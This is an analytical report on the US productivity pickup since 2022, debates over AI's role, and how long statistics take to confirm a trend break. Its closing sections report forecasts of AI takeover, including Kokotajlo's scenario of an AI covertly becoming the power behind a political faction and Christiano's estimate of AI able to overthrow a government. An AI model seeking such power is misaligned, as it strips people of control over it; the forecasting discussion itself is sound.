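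These growth rates fit an AI boom but do not show that AI caused the pickup. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* lists productivity growth of 3.0 percent for 2024, so growth slowed in 2025, even though more companies were using AI and the tools were better. One year's slowdown could easily be noise, but it weakens the case that AI is responsible, because growth did not rise along with AI use.

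Investment is better evidence that something has changed. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in spending on data centers and their chips. They also think AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving, so they expect it to have large effects on productivity growth for many years.

So far, however, they find only small ones, and conclude that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predated the spread of generative AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even in 2026 most American companies were using AI lightly or not at all, so AI could hardly have raised economy-wide productivity in 2023.

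This argument is strong for the first years of the pickup but weaker for the most recent ones. If an earlier cause faded while AI's contribution grew, total productivity growth could have stayed near 2 or 2.5 percent throughout. The date when growth first accelerated would then not show what sustained it later. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

### Capital or fewer hours?

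The gap between labor productivity and TFP is the center of the disagreement. In standard growth accounting, with small adjustments for workers' skills left out:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour

CSIS reports that labor productivity grew roughly 2.5 percent over the four quarters ending in the first quarter of 2026, while utilization-adjusted TFP grew 0.07 percent. Almost all of the labor productivity growth must therefore have come from more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, or more intensive use of existing workers and machines.

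San Francisco Fed economists infer that AI-related investment may be giving workers better tools, such as new software and more computing capacity, before the wider efficiency gains arrive. On this reading, total factor productivity (TFP) growth is weak because those gains take longer to appear. In 1996, labor productivity also accelerated before TFP did.

CSIS objects that the total stock of capital has been growing more slowly than in 2013–2019, despite the data centers. Capital per hour can still rise faster if growth in hours slows even more. CSIS estimates that growth in labor input fell by about 1.3 percentage points a year while output growth barely changed. Suppose that capital's share of costs is 35 percent:

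| Growth per year (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Hours | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Capital per hour | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to labor productivity growth | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In this example, the contribution of capital doubles even though companies are adding equipment more slowly. The growth accounts would show capital deepening, but the cause would be slower growth in hours.

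That does not rule out AI, because a labor-saving technology also lets companies produce the same output with fewer hours. CSIS counters that such a technology should have come with faster growth in capital. This argument depends on official figures capturing most of the relevant investment, and CSIS acknowledges that severe mismeasurement of intangible capital would undermine it. The cost of training staff and reorganizing a company around AI is hard to find in the national accounts. Greenspan made the same complaint about computers in 1995.

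### The case for labor hoarding

Luck attributes the pickup to labor hoarding. Companies kept more workers in 2020 and 2021 than they needed because they expected demand to return and did not want to hire and train people again. Since 2022, they have let their workforces shrink or grow slowly to match the amount of work. Output per hour rises during this adjustment without new technology, and stops rising once the surplus is gone.

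The best evidence comes from Luck's comparison of industries, which used six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of the measures predicted which industries had the largest fall in hours growth after 2022, or which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024. The amount of labor an industry had retained during the pandemic did predict the fall in hours growth, and it remained a strong predictor when Luck included each AI measure in the same regression.

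This is a serious problem for the view that AI had already moved whole industries by 2024, but less of a problem for the view that it began to matter in 2025 or 2026. The positive result also concerns hours, and Luck infers the link to productivity from it. But an industry could cut hours because it had too many workers, faced weak demand or could not find enough new workers.

CSIS also compares the pickup with earlier ones. From 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, compared with its usual 3 percent. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, output grew more slowly, and productivity rose because hours worked fell. Luck thinks the years since 2022 resemble the period after 2009. He rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because hours were still rising then.

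The comparison understates how different the supply of labor is today. If productivity grows 2.5 percent, output grows 4 percent when hours worked grow 1.5 percent, but only 2.5 percent when hours do not grow. Slow output growth is therefore weak evidence against a productivity boom when few additional workers are available. Output has also accelerated since. *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* (McBride 2026) lists annualized GDP growth of 2.5, 2.2 and 4.3 percent for the first three quarters of 2026, an average of 3.0 percent.

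Employers did not seem to be getting rid of surplus workers in late 2026. Payroll employment was almost unchanged in November, falling by 6,000, and the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Economists quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describe weak hiring, few layoffs and slow growth in the labor force. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo adds that people who stay in their jobs are not moving to ones that suit them better, which may be holding productivity back.

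Labor hoarding can also explain only a limited period of strong growth. If productivity would otherwise have grown 1.3 percent a year, hoarding can explain growth of 2.4 percent only if companies release surplus labor equal to 1.1 percent of hours every year. Three years of this would require an initial surplus of about 3.3 percent, and five years would require 5.5 percent. A 3 percent surplus after the pandemic is plausible, but a 5 percent surplus that companies were still paying for in 2027 would be hard to explain. Each further year of strong growth therefore makes hoarding less likely to be the main cause.

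The evidence suggests that labor hoarding and starting from a weak 2022 explain a good part of the early pickup, and that AI explains little of the growth through 2024. The evidence is much less informative about 2025 and 2026. Some official forecasts already count on AI. CSIS reports that in February 2026, CBO adjusted its projection of productivity growth for AI for the first time. CBO estimates that a 0.1-point change in productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that losing the gains from slower growth in hours, equivalent to a forecasting error of about 0.7 points a year, would raise borrowing by about $2.2 trillion.

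### Data that could separate the explanations

Industry figures offer the most direct test of AI's effect on productivity. The figures available when Luck wrote ended in 2024. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published results for 2025 in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, so economists can now repeat the comparison with another year of AI use. If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most, including those that did not hoard labor in the pandemic, should start to show faster productivity growth than the rest.

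A recovery in hiring would be another good test, because the explanations imply different things about output:

| Explanation | If growth in hours recovers | Utilization-adjusted TFP | Industries with the largest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is raising the trend | Output growth rises by a similar amount | Accelerates after the investment boom | Heavy users of AI |
| An earlier cause raised the trend | Output growth rises by a similar amount | Stronger than in the 2010s, but no link to AI use | The same ones as before AI spread |
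| Companies were releasing hoarded labor | Productivity growth falls back toward 1.3 percent | Stays weak | Those that kept the most surplus workers |

For example, if hours began to grow 1 percent a year and output growth rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, productivity would keep growing at 2.5 percent even as companies added workers. If output growth stayed at 2.5 percent, productivity growth would drop to 1.5 percent. Neither result would be conclusive within a year, since new employees need time to learn their jobs and the first output figures may be wrong.

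The benchmark revisions could help test Baker's immigration explanation, and so help establish how much of the pickup actually happened. If unauthorized workers caused the large revisions of 2024 and 2025, revisions should stay small as long as immigration is low. The preliminary figure for March 2026 is consistent with this. Researchers could also check whether earlier revisions were largest in the industries and states with the most unauthorized workers.

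It will be hardest to tell whether AI is replacing an earlier cause of productivity growth, because growth in total productivity and in economy-wide TFP might both stay the same. Only industry data could show the source of growth shifting toward heavy users of AI. BLS published its industry figures for 2025 almost 11 months after that year ended. On the same schedule, the first industry results for 2026 would arrive in late 2027.

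## Why a change in trend takes years to confirm

Recognition lags have ranged from four months for the start of a recession to almost nine years for a change in productivity growth.

| Change | When it began | Marker of recognition | Lag | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity slowdown of the 1970s | Second quarter of 1973 | Council of Economic Advisers cuts its trend estimate to 1.5 percent, early 1979 | More than 5½ years | Belief in the old trend, and a recession that hid the change |
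| Productivity revival of the 1990s | Mid-1995 | CBO projects trend growth above 2 percent, early 2000 | About 4½ years | Waiting for more years of data |
| Productivity slowdown of the 2000s | Between late 2003 and early 2006 | Fernald's paper of September 2012 | 6½ to almost 9 years | Early figures that were too high, then the financial crisis |
| Starts of US recessions since 1980 | Month of each peak | NBER announcement | 4 to 12 months | Waiting for more months of data |
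| Ends of US recessions since 1980 | Month of each trough | NBER announcement | 8 to 21 months | Ruling out a relapse |
| Britain's recovery from the pandemic | By the end of 2021 | ONS revision of September 2023 | At least 20 months | Late data on companies' purchases |
| Productivity pickup since 2022 | About the end of 2022 | None yet | Almost 4 years so far | A small change in volatile data |

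Some markers are stricter than others, so choosing different ones would change individual lags. But changes in trend productivity growth have generally taken several times as long to recognize as the starts of recessions, even though the same agencies supplied much of the data. The main reason is that these changes were small compared with ordinary quarter-to-quarter variation in growth.

### How many quarters it takes

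Glaser and colleagues found that annualized quarterly growth in output per hour had a standard deviation of 2.90 percentage points from 2000 to 2015, measured after five years of revisions. If trend growth rose from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, a quarter with 4 percent growth would be unremarkable before or after the change.

Averages vary less. As with revisions, if quarters are independent, the average over *n* of them has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of quarterly growth. To test for a rise, an analyst can set a threshold that the average would exceed only 5 percent of the time if nothing had changed. The analyst then needs enough quarters to have a good chance, say 80 percent, of exceeding the threshold if growth has really risen by *d* points. The required number is:

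n = ((z1 + z2) × s / d)²

The values of z1 and z2 come from the normal distribution. A 5 percent risk of a false alarm gives z1 = 1.64, and a 20 percent risk of missing a real rise gives z2 = 0.84. With *s* = 2.9 points, the results are as follows:

| Rise in average growth (points) | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 5¾ |
| 3 | 6 | 1½ |
| 10 | 1 | ¼ |

For the one-point rise, the average over 52 quarters has a standard deviation of 2.9/√52 = 0.40 points. If the old trend was 1.5 percent, the threshold is 1.5 + 1.64 × 0.40 = 2.16 percent. The new trend of 2.5 percent is 0.84 standard deviations above that, so the average has the required 80 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

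Halving the size of a change quadruples the time needed to confirm it, because the formula squares the size. A ten-point change shows up in a single quarter, and a collapse as large as the one in early 2020 was obvious within months.

An analyst may also detect a small change early by luck. After five years, the chance of detecting a one-point rise is already 46 percent. But an analyst who has found nothing by then has learned little, since a real rise of that size would go undetected more than half the time.

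### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that quarters are independent and that the analyst knows the old average exactly, knows when the change began and tests for it only once. These conditions rarely hold in practice, which usually makes the wait longer.

The old average is itself an estimate. If it comes from *m* past quarters and the simple formula gives *N*, the number of new quarters needed is:

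1/n = 1/N − 1/m

The slow growth before the 1990s revival lasted 22 years, or 88 quarters. With only that much history, the wait to detect a 1.5-point rise increases from 23 to 31 quarters, and the wait for a one-point rise from 52 to 127. If the old trend had lasted less than 13 years, an analyst could not detect a one-point rise with the required reliability, however long the new trend continued.

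Dependence between quarters can shorten the wait if errors in the level of output cancel over time. But booms and slumps last for more than a quarter, so strong quarters tend to come together, which lengthens the wait. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points for quarterly growth in Canadian output per worker, and 0.6 points for averages over 16 quarters. If quarters were independent, the second figure would be 0.5. The difference would increase the wait by more than 40 percent, though some of it may come from real changes in the trend.

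The wait also depends on the period used to measure *s*. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) gives a standard deviation of 3.9 points for American productivity growth since the Second World War, which would raise the wait for a one-point change to 94 quarters. The years 2000–2015, however, include the mid-2000s slowdown, so *s* for that period overstates how much growth varied around its trend. Removing this effect would lower the wait from 52 to about 47 quarters.

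Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one. Tests that add one new quarter at a time share most of their data, so their combined risk is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

Van Norden's simulations provide a check on the formula. He created thousands of artificial productivity series with a known break, based on Canadian data with a trend of 1.4 percent and a quarterly standard deviation of 1.7 points. He then counted how often a test designed for recent breaks found the break. The table compares his results with the formula's, using the same standard deviation and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

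| Rise in trend growth (points) | Chance of detection | Quarters, formula | Quarters, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 16 | About 20 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 4 | About 6 |
| 1.4 | 90% | 13 | About 20 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 1 | Fewer than 4 |

For the two smaller rises, the simulated test took 25 to 50 percent longer than the formula suggests, even though van Norden gave it the correct date of the break.

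### Were economists slow?

With the same risks of error as before and *s* = 2.9 points, the formula gives a rough standard for judging the actual lags.

| Change | Size (points) | Time needed by the formula | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the 1970s | −1.5 | 5¾ years | More than 5½ years |
| Revival of the 1990s | +1.55 | 5½ years | About 4½ years |
| Slowdown of the 2000s | −1.9 | 3¾ years | 6½ to almost 9 years |
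| Pickup since 2022 | +1.1 | 10¾ years | Almost 4 years so far |

Official forecasters took about as long to recognize the shifts in productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s as the statistics required. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth (*s*) is about equal to the size of each shift (*d*), so the formula gives (1.64 + 0.84)², or about six years.

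For the 1990s revival, the test would have had a 58 percent chance of detecting the change by mid-1998 and 73 percent by early 2000. The economist Kevin Stiroh, using data through the third quarter of 1998, wrote that it was "still too early to tell" whether the long period of slow growth had ended. By 2000, forecasters also had evidence that the formula omits, such as the boom in computer investment, which may explain why they were slightly ahead of the formula.

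Unlike the other two changes, the slowdown of the 2000s took economists three to five years longer to detect than the formula suggests, even though it was the largest of the three and should have been the easiest to detect. The likely reasons are misleading early figures and the financial crisis.

The formula implies that confirming the pickup since 2022 would take until late 2033. If the true increase is only the 0.7 points measured from the end of 2019, confirmation would take more than 26 years. Economists' continuing disagreement is therefore to be expected, whether or not the new trend is real.

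### Searching for a break at an unknown date

Analysts don't know beforehand when the trend changed. One solution is to try every possible date, compare average growth before and after it, and keep the date with the largest difference. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviewed such methods and applied them to productivity in American manufacturing of durable goods, such as cars and machinery.

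A search over hundreds of dates will always turn up some difference by chance, so the largest one has to meet a stricter standard than a difference at a date chosen in advance. The economist Donald Andrews calculated that standard in 1993. Using monthly data from 1947 to early 2001, Hansen found that a difference as large as the one he observed would occur by chance only about once in 600 samples. The estimated break was around 1994 in some of his series and in 1997 in others.

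The test needs enough observations on both sides of a possible break, so users normally don't look for breaks in the first and last 15 percent of the data. In Hansen's series, this would have ruled out the last eight years. A standard test run in early 2001 could not have found a break after early 1993, so it would have missed the whole productivity revival.

Hansen excluded only the last 5 percent of the data, or 33 months. To check whether this was safe, van Norden simulated 10,000 series without a break and found that a test that should have given a false alarm 1 percent of the time gave one 2.3 percent of the time. After his correction, the probability of getting a result as strong as Hansen's if there were no break rose from about one in 600 to about one in 100, which is still strong evidence of a break. But Hansen's paper came out six years after the date usually given for the revival.

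Andrews later developed a test for breaks near the end of the data, which checks whether recent figures are unusually far from what past patterns predict. When van Norden applied it to every quarterly vintage of Canadian productivity data from 1990 to 2009, most signs of a break appeared during recessions and soon disappeared. The evidence for a break in early 1999 lasted until Canada revised its GDP figures in May 2002, then vanished. Revisions also created strong evidence of breaks in parts of the 1990s that nobody could have found in the original figures.

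The choice of series can matter as much as the choice of test. When Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in the American nonfarm sector, the result fell short of the usual standard, but it easily met that standard when they included farming.

### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich tried to detect breaks sooner by using data on pay and consumption as well as output. In standard growth theory, all three, each divided by hours worked, follow the same long-run trend. Workers receive a fairly stable share of what they produce, so pay eventually keeps up with productivity. Households that become permanently richer consume more. Each series is therefore an imperfect measure of the same trend.

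Under the formula, averaging three series with equally large, independent errors would cut the error variance to one third and the wait to confirm a one-point rise from 52 quarters to 17. The real errors are correlated because all three series use the same hours data and similar price data. With a correlation of 0.5, the wait would be 35 quarters.

Kahn and Rich combined the three series with data on hours, which help identify the business cycle. Like the San Francisco Fed's model of the current pickup, their model has a high-growth and a low-growth regime. They found that productivity data alone could not establish a return to high growth in the 1990s, but the combined data could. The model put the probability of high growth at 63 percent using data through the third quarter of 1998, and above 90 percent two quarters later.

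They say that their method would have detected the switch within one quarter of when it happened, but they date the switch by the same model's estimate in hindsight, which is 1998 at a threshold of 50 percent. Measured from mid-1995, the model took more than three and a half years to reach a probability above 90 percent, roughly a year less than CBO took. They also used revised data and estimated the model from the full period, including the boom it was supposed to detect.

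The Cleveland Fed later ran the model on the data available each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in the 1998 vintage, and by 1999 the estimates were almost the same as those made with today's data. For the slowdown of the 2000s, the shift was clear in the 2006 vintage, and the estimates almost matched today's by 2007. In 2011, the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics reported the model's forecast that productivity growth would be below 2 percent over the next five years. That forecast was good, and it came a year before Fernald's paper.

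But the model's estimates were not always stable. In September 2006 it estimated a probability of well under 10 percent that the economy had been in the low-growth regime in early 2006, according to van Norden. By December 2008 the estimate for the same quarter was well over 95 percent, and 15 months later it was below 60 percent. An analyst could have announced a slowdown at the end of 2008 and had to withdraw the claim in 2010, although the slowdown was real.

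Using more series also exposes the model to more revisions. In August 2024 it indicated continued low growth. BEA then revised several years of data, which raised annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption per hour and 0.35 for hourly pay. With these revisions and one more quarter of data, the model's probability of high growth rose to 41 percent. The Cleveland Fed suspects that the consumption and pay figures contributed more to this rise than the productivity figures did.

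*Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP growth* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about such methods. It presents a model that lets both long-run growth and the size of business cycles change over time, and reports timely and reliable detection with real-time data. But its main example is a slowdown that mostly came before the Great Recession, so the model's designers already knew about it.

### How forecasters learn

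The simple rule that Edge and colleagues applied to the data of the 1970s also describes how forecasters adjust their views:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If the estimate is 1.5 percent and productivity grows 3 percent in a year, the rule raises the estimate by 0.115 × 1.5 = 0.17 percentage points. If growth stays at 3 percent, the estimate reaches about 2.2 percent after five years and about 2.6 percent after ten.

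The best fraction depends on how much the trend moves compared with temporary swings. A value of 0.115 implies that yearly changes in the trend have only 1.5 percent of the variance of temporary swings in growth. A larger fraction would speed up learning but make the estimate less stable. Edge and colleagues also considered 0.08 and 0.22:

| Fraction | Years to close half the gap to a new trend | Effect of one year with growth 3 points above the estimate |
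|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 | +0.24 points |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | +0.35 points |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | +0.66 points |

With the largest fraction, forecasters would have recognized the 1990s revival years earlier, but they would also have changed their long-run forecasts sharply after every good or bad year. The best fraction is hard to determine. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the range of uncertainty was so wide that it included zero, which would mean never revising the estimate.

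The rule with a fraction of 0.115, applied to the data available each January, closely followed the official and private forecasts of the 1970s and 1990s. Williams, who leads the New York Fed and helped develop the rule, reports in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026) that it has continued to match the average professional forecast in the two decades since. He calls the slow adjustment "the recognition problem" and attributes it to the behavior of the data, saying it "is not due to a failure of imagination".

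Edge and colleagues chose the rule before the later data existed, so those data are a fair test of whether it describes how forecasters behave. Whether forecasters should follow it is less certain. The rule is the best possible if the trend drifts in small random steps. If the trend stays constant for decades and then jumps by 1.5 points, forecasters should hold their estimate steady at first and revise it quickly once the evidence accumulates. Kahn and Rich's model works more like this, and its results for 1998 and 1999 suggest that forecasters could have revised their estimates somewhat faster.

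Indirect evidence suggests that households and companies also learn slowly. In Edge and colleagues' model of the economy, people who immediately recognize a faster trend expect to be richer, so they consume more and work less. Interest rates rise and investment falls. If people learn gradually, the same change produces a long boom in employment and investment, as in the late 1990s. This match with the late 1990s supports slow learning only if the rest of the model is right.

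### Hindsight and revisions

Edge and colleagues' rule treats the latest data as accurate and has no separate business cycle. Goto and colleagues' model allows for both revisions and cycles. It splits growth into a drifting trend and a cycle that fades quickly, with about 40 percent of a swing remaining after one year and 11 percent after two. It treats each published figure as true growth plus measurement errors, and calculates how much weight to give the first estimate and each revision.

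Their measure of uncertainty is a variance, so its square root gives the margin of error. The table shows how both fall for trend growth in labor productivity, as percentages of their values before any data for the year exist.

| Data available | Uncertainty left (%) | Margin of error left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 81 | 90 |
| Revisions over about a year | 79 | 89 |
| First major overhaul of the data | 69 | 83 |
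| All revisions | 67 | 82 |
| Twelve more years of growth figures | 26 | 51 |

Hindsight reduces the uncertainty by 41 points, about three times as much as revisions alone. Revisions during the first year have almost no effect, and most of the benefit comes from the first major overhaul, which can be years away. With twelve more years of data, the margin of error is still half its original size.

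The model's early estimates show changes in trend a few years late and sometimes show false ones around recessions. The correct speed of learning is uncertain here too. In the main version, a first estimate one point higher raises the estimated trend by 0.16 points. When Goto and colleagues changed their starting assumptions about the likely size of shocks, the effect fell to less than 0.06 points. Edge and colleagues' 0.115 lies between the two results.

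### What better statistics could change

Faster publication would save very little time. BLS publishes its first productivity figure within 40 days of the end of a quarter, so publishing it immediately would shorten a lag of four and a half years by about 2 percent.

Faster revisions would help somewhat more. In Goto and colleagues' model, having the fully revised figure at once would reduce the margin of error by about a tenth, from 90 to 82 percent of its original size. The estimate that detecting a one-point rise takes 52 quarters already assumes data of this quality, because it uses a standard deviation of 2.9 points, calculated from figures with five years of revisions. The first estimates have a smaller standard deviation, 2.42 points, partly because BEA fills gaps in the early output data with projections. The shorter wait this implies, 36 quarters, is therefore partly artificial.

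More accurate measurement could shorten the wait itself if some of the remaining variation is error. Suppose errors account for a quarter of the variance of quarterly growth and are independent from one quarter to the next. Removing them would cut the time needed to confirm a 1.5-point change from 23 quarters to about 17. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many errors in the level of output already cancel out when growth is averaged over a long period.

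Past cases suggest that better statistics would probably remove no more than a year from a recognition lag of four to six years, except when the official data are as misleading as they were in the 2000s. In the 1970s, early data exaggerated the weakness of productivity, so better figures would not have helped forecasters recognize the slowdown sooner. In the 1990s, accurate figures for 1996 might have brought recognition forward by up to a year. In the 2000s, the official data showed the wrong trend until 2010, so better figures could have saved several years, though the recession would still have made the trend harder to identify. Using wages and consumption might save about another year, but would produce some false alarms.

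Better data can shorten a delay much more when the cause is missing information. To recognize Britain's recovery, ONS needed data on what companies bought in 2021, not several more years of growth figures. If the tax records it is studying can supply such data, they would remove most of a similar delay.

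## What the delays mean for noticing an AI-driven break

Forecasts made in late 2026 range from AI transforming the economy within a few years to AI taking decades to do so. The official figures for 2026 fit both. The size of the break mostly determines how soon later figures could show which forecasts are right. Economists might need until 2040 to confirm a small rise in productivity growth, but only a few months to confirm explosive growth.

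### Two forecasts that fit the same data

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread the way electricity and other powerful technologies did. Their essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes four stages between a technical advance and its effect on society. Developers build a model and then turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Better models do little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold "over decades". If they are right, official data would show productivity growth rising gradually,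 and at different times in different industries.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sharp break. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then speed up its own development so much that it matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives two other forecasts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20 percent chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces such AI before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, puts the chance at more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano,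 a safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows its development.

None of these forecasts requires strong productivity figures beforehand. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models can't yet automate all white-collar work because they lack basic learning abilities. On this view, AI's effect on productivity should still be small in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect a small effect, and Carollo and colleagues found one.

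Unremarkable data therefore hardly change the odds between the two views. Suppose the slow view implied a 95 percent chance of unremarkable data through 2026, and the sharp-break view implied an 85 percent chance. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should, after seeing such data, put the probability of the slow view at 95 / (95 + 85) = 53 percent.

### Three scenarios with dates

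Suppose growth changes at the start of 2027. The detection formula gives the number of quarters needed to detect the change, assuming the same variation in quarterly growth and the same risks of error as before. The table adds the publication lag.

| Change from January 2027 | Quarters needed | Last quarter needed | Official figure published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises 1 point | 52 | Fourth quarter of 2039 | February 2040 |
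| Productivity growth rises 3 points | 6 | Second quarter of 2028 | August 2028 |
| GDP growth jumps from 2.5 to at least 10 percent | 1 | First quarter of 2027 | Late April 2027 |

In the first scenario, the publication lag adds only about a month to a wait of 13 years. The wait would end in the year Erdil gives as his median date for full automation. This scenario is also the closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so if they are right, it will take a very long time to confirm that with official data.

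In the second scenario, confirmation would come in 2027 or later, but before 2030, Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027. If productivity growth rose only after that, at the start of 2028, economists could not confirm the rise until August 2029.

The unresolved pickup in productivity growth since 2022 makes these dates less certain. If growth had already shifted in 2023, analysts would have only 16 quarters of data on the trend that AI then changed. They would need nine quarters instead of six to confirm a 3-point rise, which would delay confirmation until May 2029. They could not confirm a further 1-point rise with the required reliability at all. Using a longer comparison period would avoid this problem, but it might lead analysts to credit AI with growth that began before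 it.

A jump to 10 percent growth would be unmistakable in the first estimate of GDP growth, which is revised by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Economists might still wait for a second strong quarter, because a rebound from a slump can also produce a single strong quarter. The estimate for that second quarter would arrive in late July.

Such a sudden jump is unlikely, however. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double incomes in 15 years. Double-digit growth would require AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and to speed up technological progress by automating research. Companies would also have to invest and find buyers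 for the extra output without cyberattacks destroying much of the gain, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.

This last condition is a matter of arithmetic. If the output of automated industries grows 30 percent a year and everything else grows 2 percent, total growth depends on how much people spend on each. With 10 percent of spending on the automated industries, it is:

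0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.8 percent

The automated industries would need to make up about 29 percent of spending for total growth to reach 10 percent. Moll and Imas have bet that annual growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent through 2033. Because 15 percent is so far from normal, we can use official figures to settle that bet within weeks of the end of 2033. Growth at their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent would be a rise of two to three points, which would take 6 to 13 quarters to confirm.

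Growth might also speed up in steps. Suppose AI raises productivity growth by 1 point in 2027, 3 points in 2028 and 9 points in 2029. With data through the end of 2028, a test of average growth since the start of 2027 would have a 62 percent chance of detecting the change. The chance would pass 80 percent only in May 2029, when the first-quarter figures are published and growth is already 9 points above the old trend.

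The same calculations show when failing to detect a break would start to be evidence against a sharp one. If a 3-point rise began in January 2030, the test would have an 80 percent chance of finding it by August 2031. Finding nothing by then would reduce the odds of such a rise by a factor of almost five, but the odds of a 1-point rise by a factor of only 1.2. These results concern growth rather than what AI can do, which is what Patel and Kokotajlo forecast.

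### Decisive events before faster growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the most important events could come years before growth accelerates. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to happen at the same time therefore has to explain why.

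Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come later. To raise growth in the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Political influence might need only one very capable system. He imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.001 percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy, far too little to notice in GDP. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so hardly anyone could buy its output.

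His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity. Its growth sped up noticeably only around 1850. Someone who watched only world output would have missed a lasting shift in power.

The example supports a narrower point than Kokotajlo needs. The conquests took two centuries, and many people noticed them without any GDP figures. He accepts that the analogy is far from perfect and that a point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

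Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute an earlier step in the argument. They think many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where it could not overcome them just by improving its own design. If they are right, AI would need wide deployment to gain much power, and that deployment would show up in economic data. But if a few systems could gain decisive influence without wide deployment, there would be no warning in GDP. The figures for 2026 cannot settle this, because the answer depends as much on how power is gained as on how fast AI improves.

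### Research that laboratories do not sell

AI may already be speeding up work that official statistics can barely measure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

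GDP figures would mostly not show an AI-driven jump in research productivity at first. When a company does research for its own use, statisticians value that research at cost, as they do in-house software. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on research in each of two years, prices do not change, and AI doubles what the researchers discover in the second year. The national accounts show $10 billion of research in both years. The extra discoveries affect GDP only when the laboratory uses them to sell better products or other companies use them to produce more.

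The spending is easier to see, because a laboratory could keep its discoveries secret much more easily than it could hide data centers. Dwarkesh Patel reports that the heaviest 10 percent of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of the company's coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day over the summer of 2026. The agents run on chips in data centers, which count as investment. Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the new computing capacity in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

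Direct evidence from laboratories can arrive sooner than official statistics, but it has serious gaps. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and fall to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent most research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

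This evidence can also take months to become public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgment on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. By comparison, BEA's first GDP estimate comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends.

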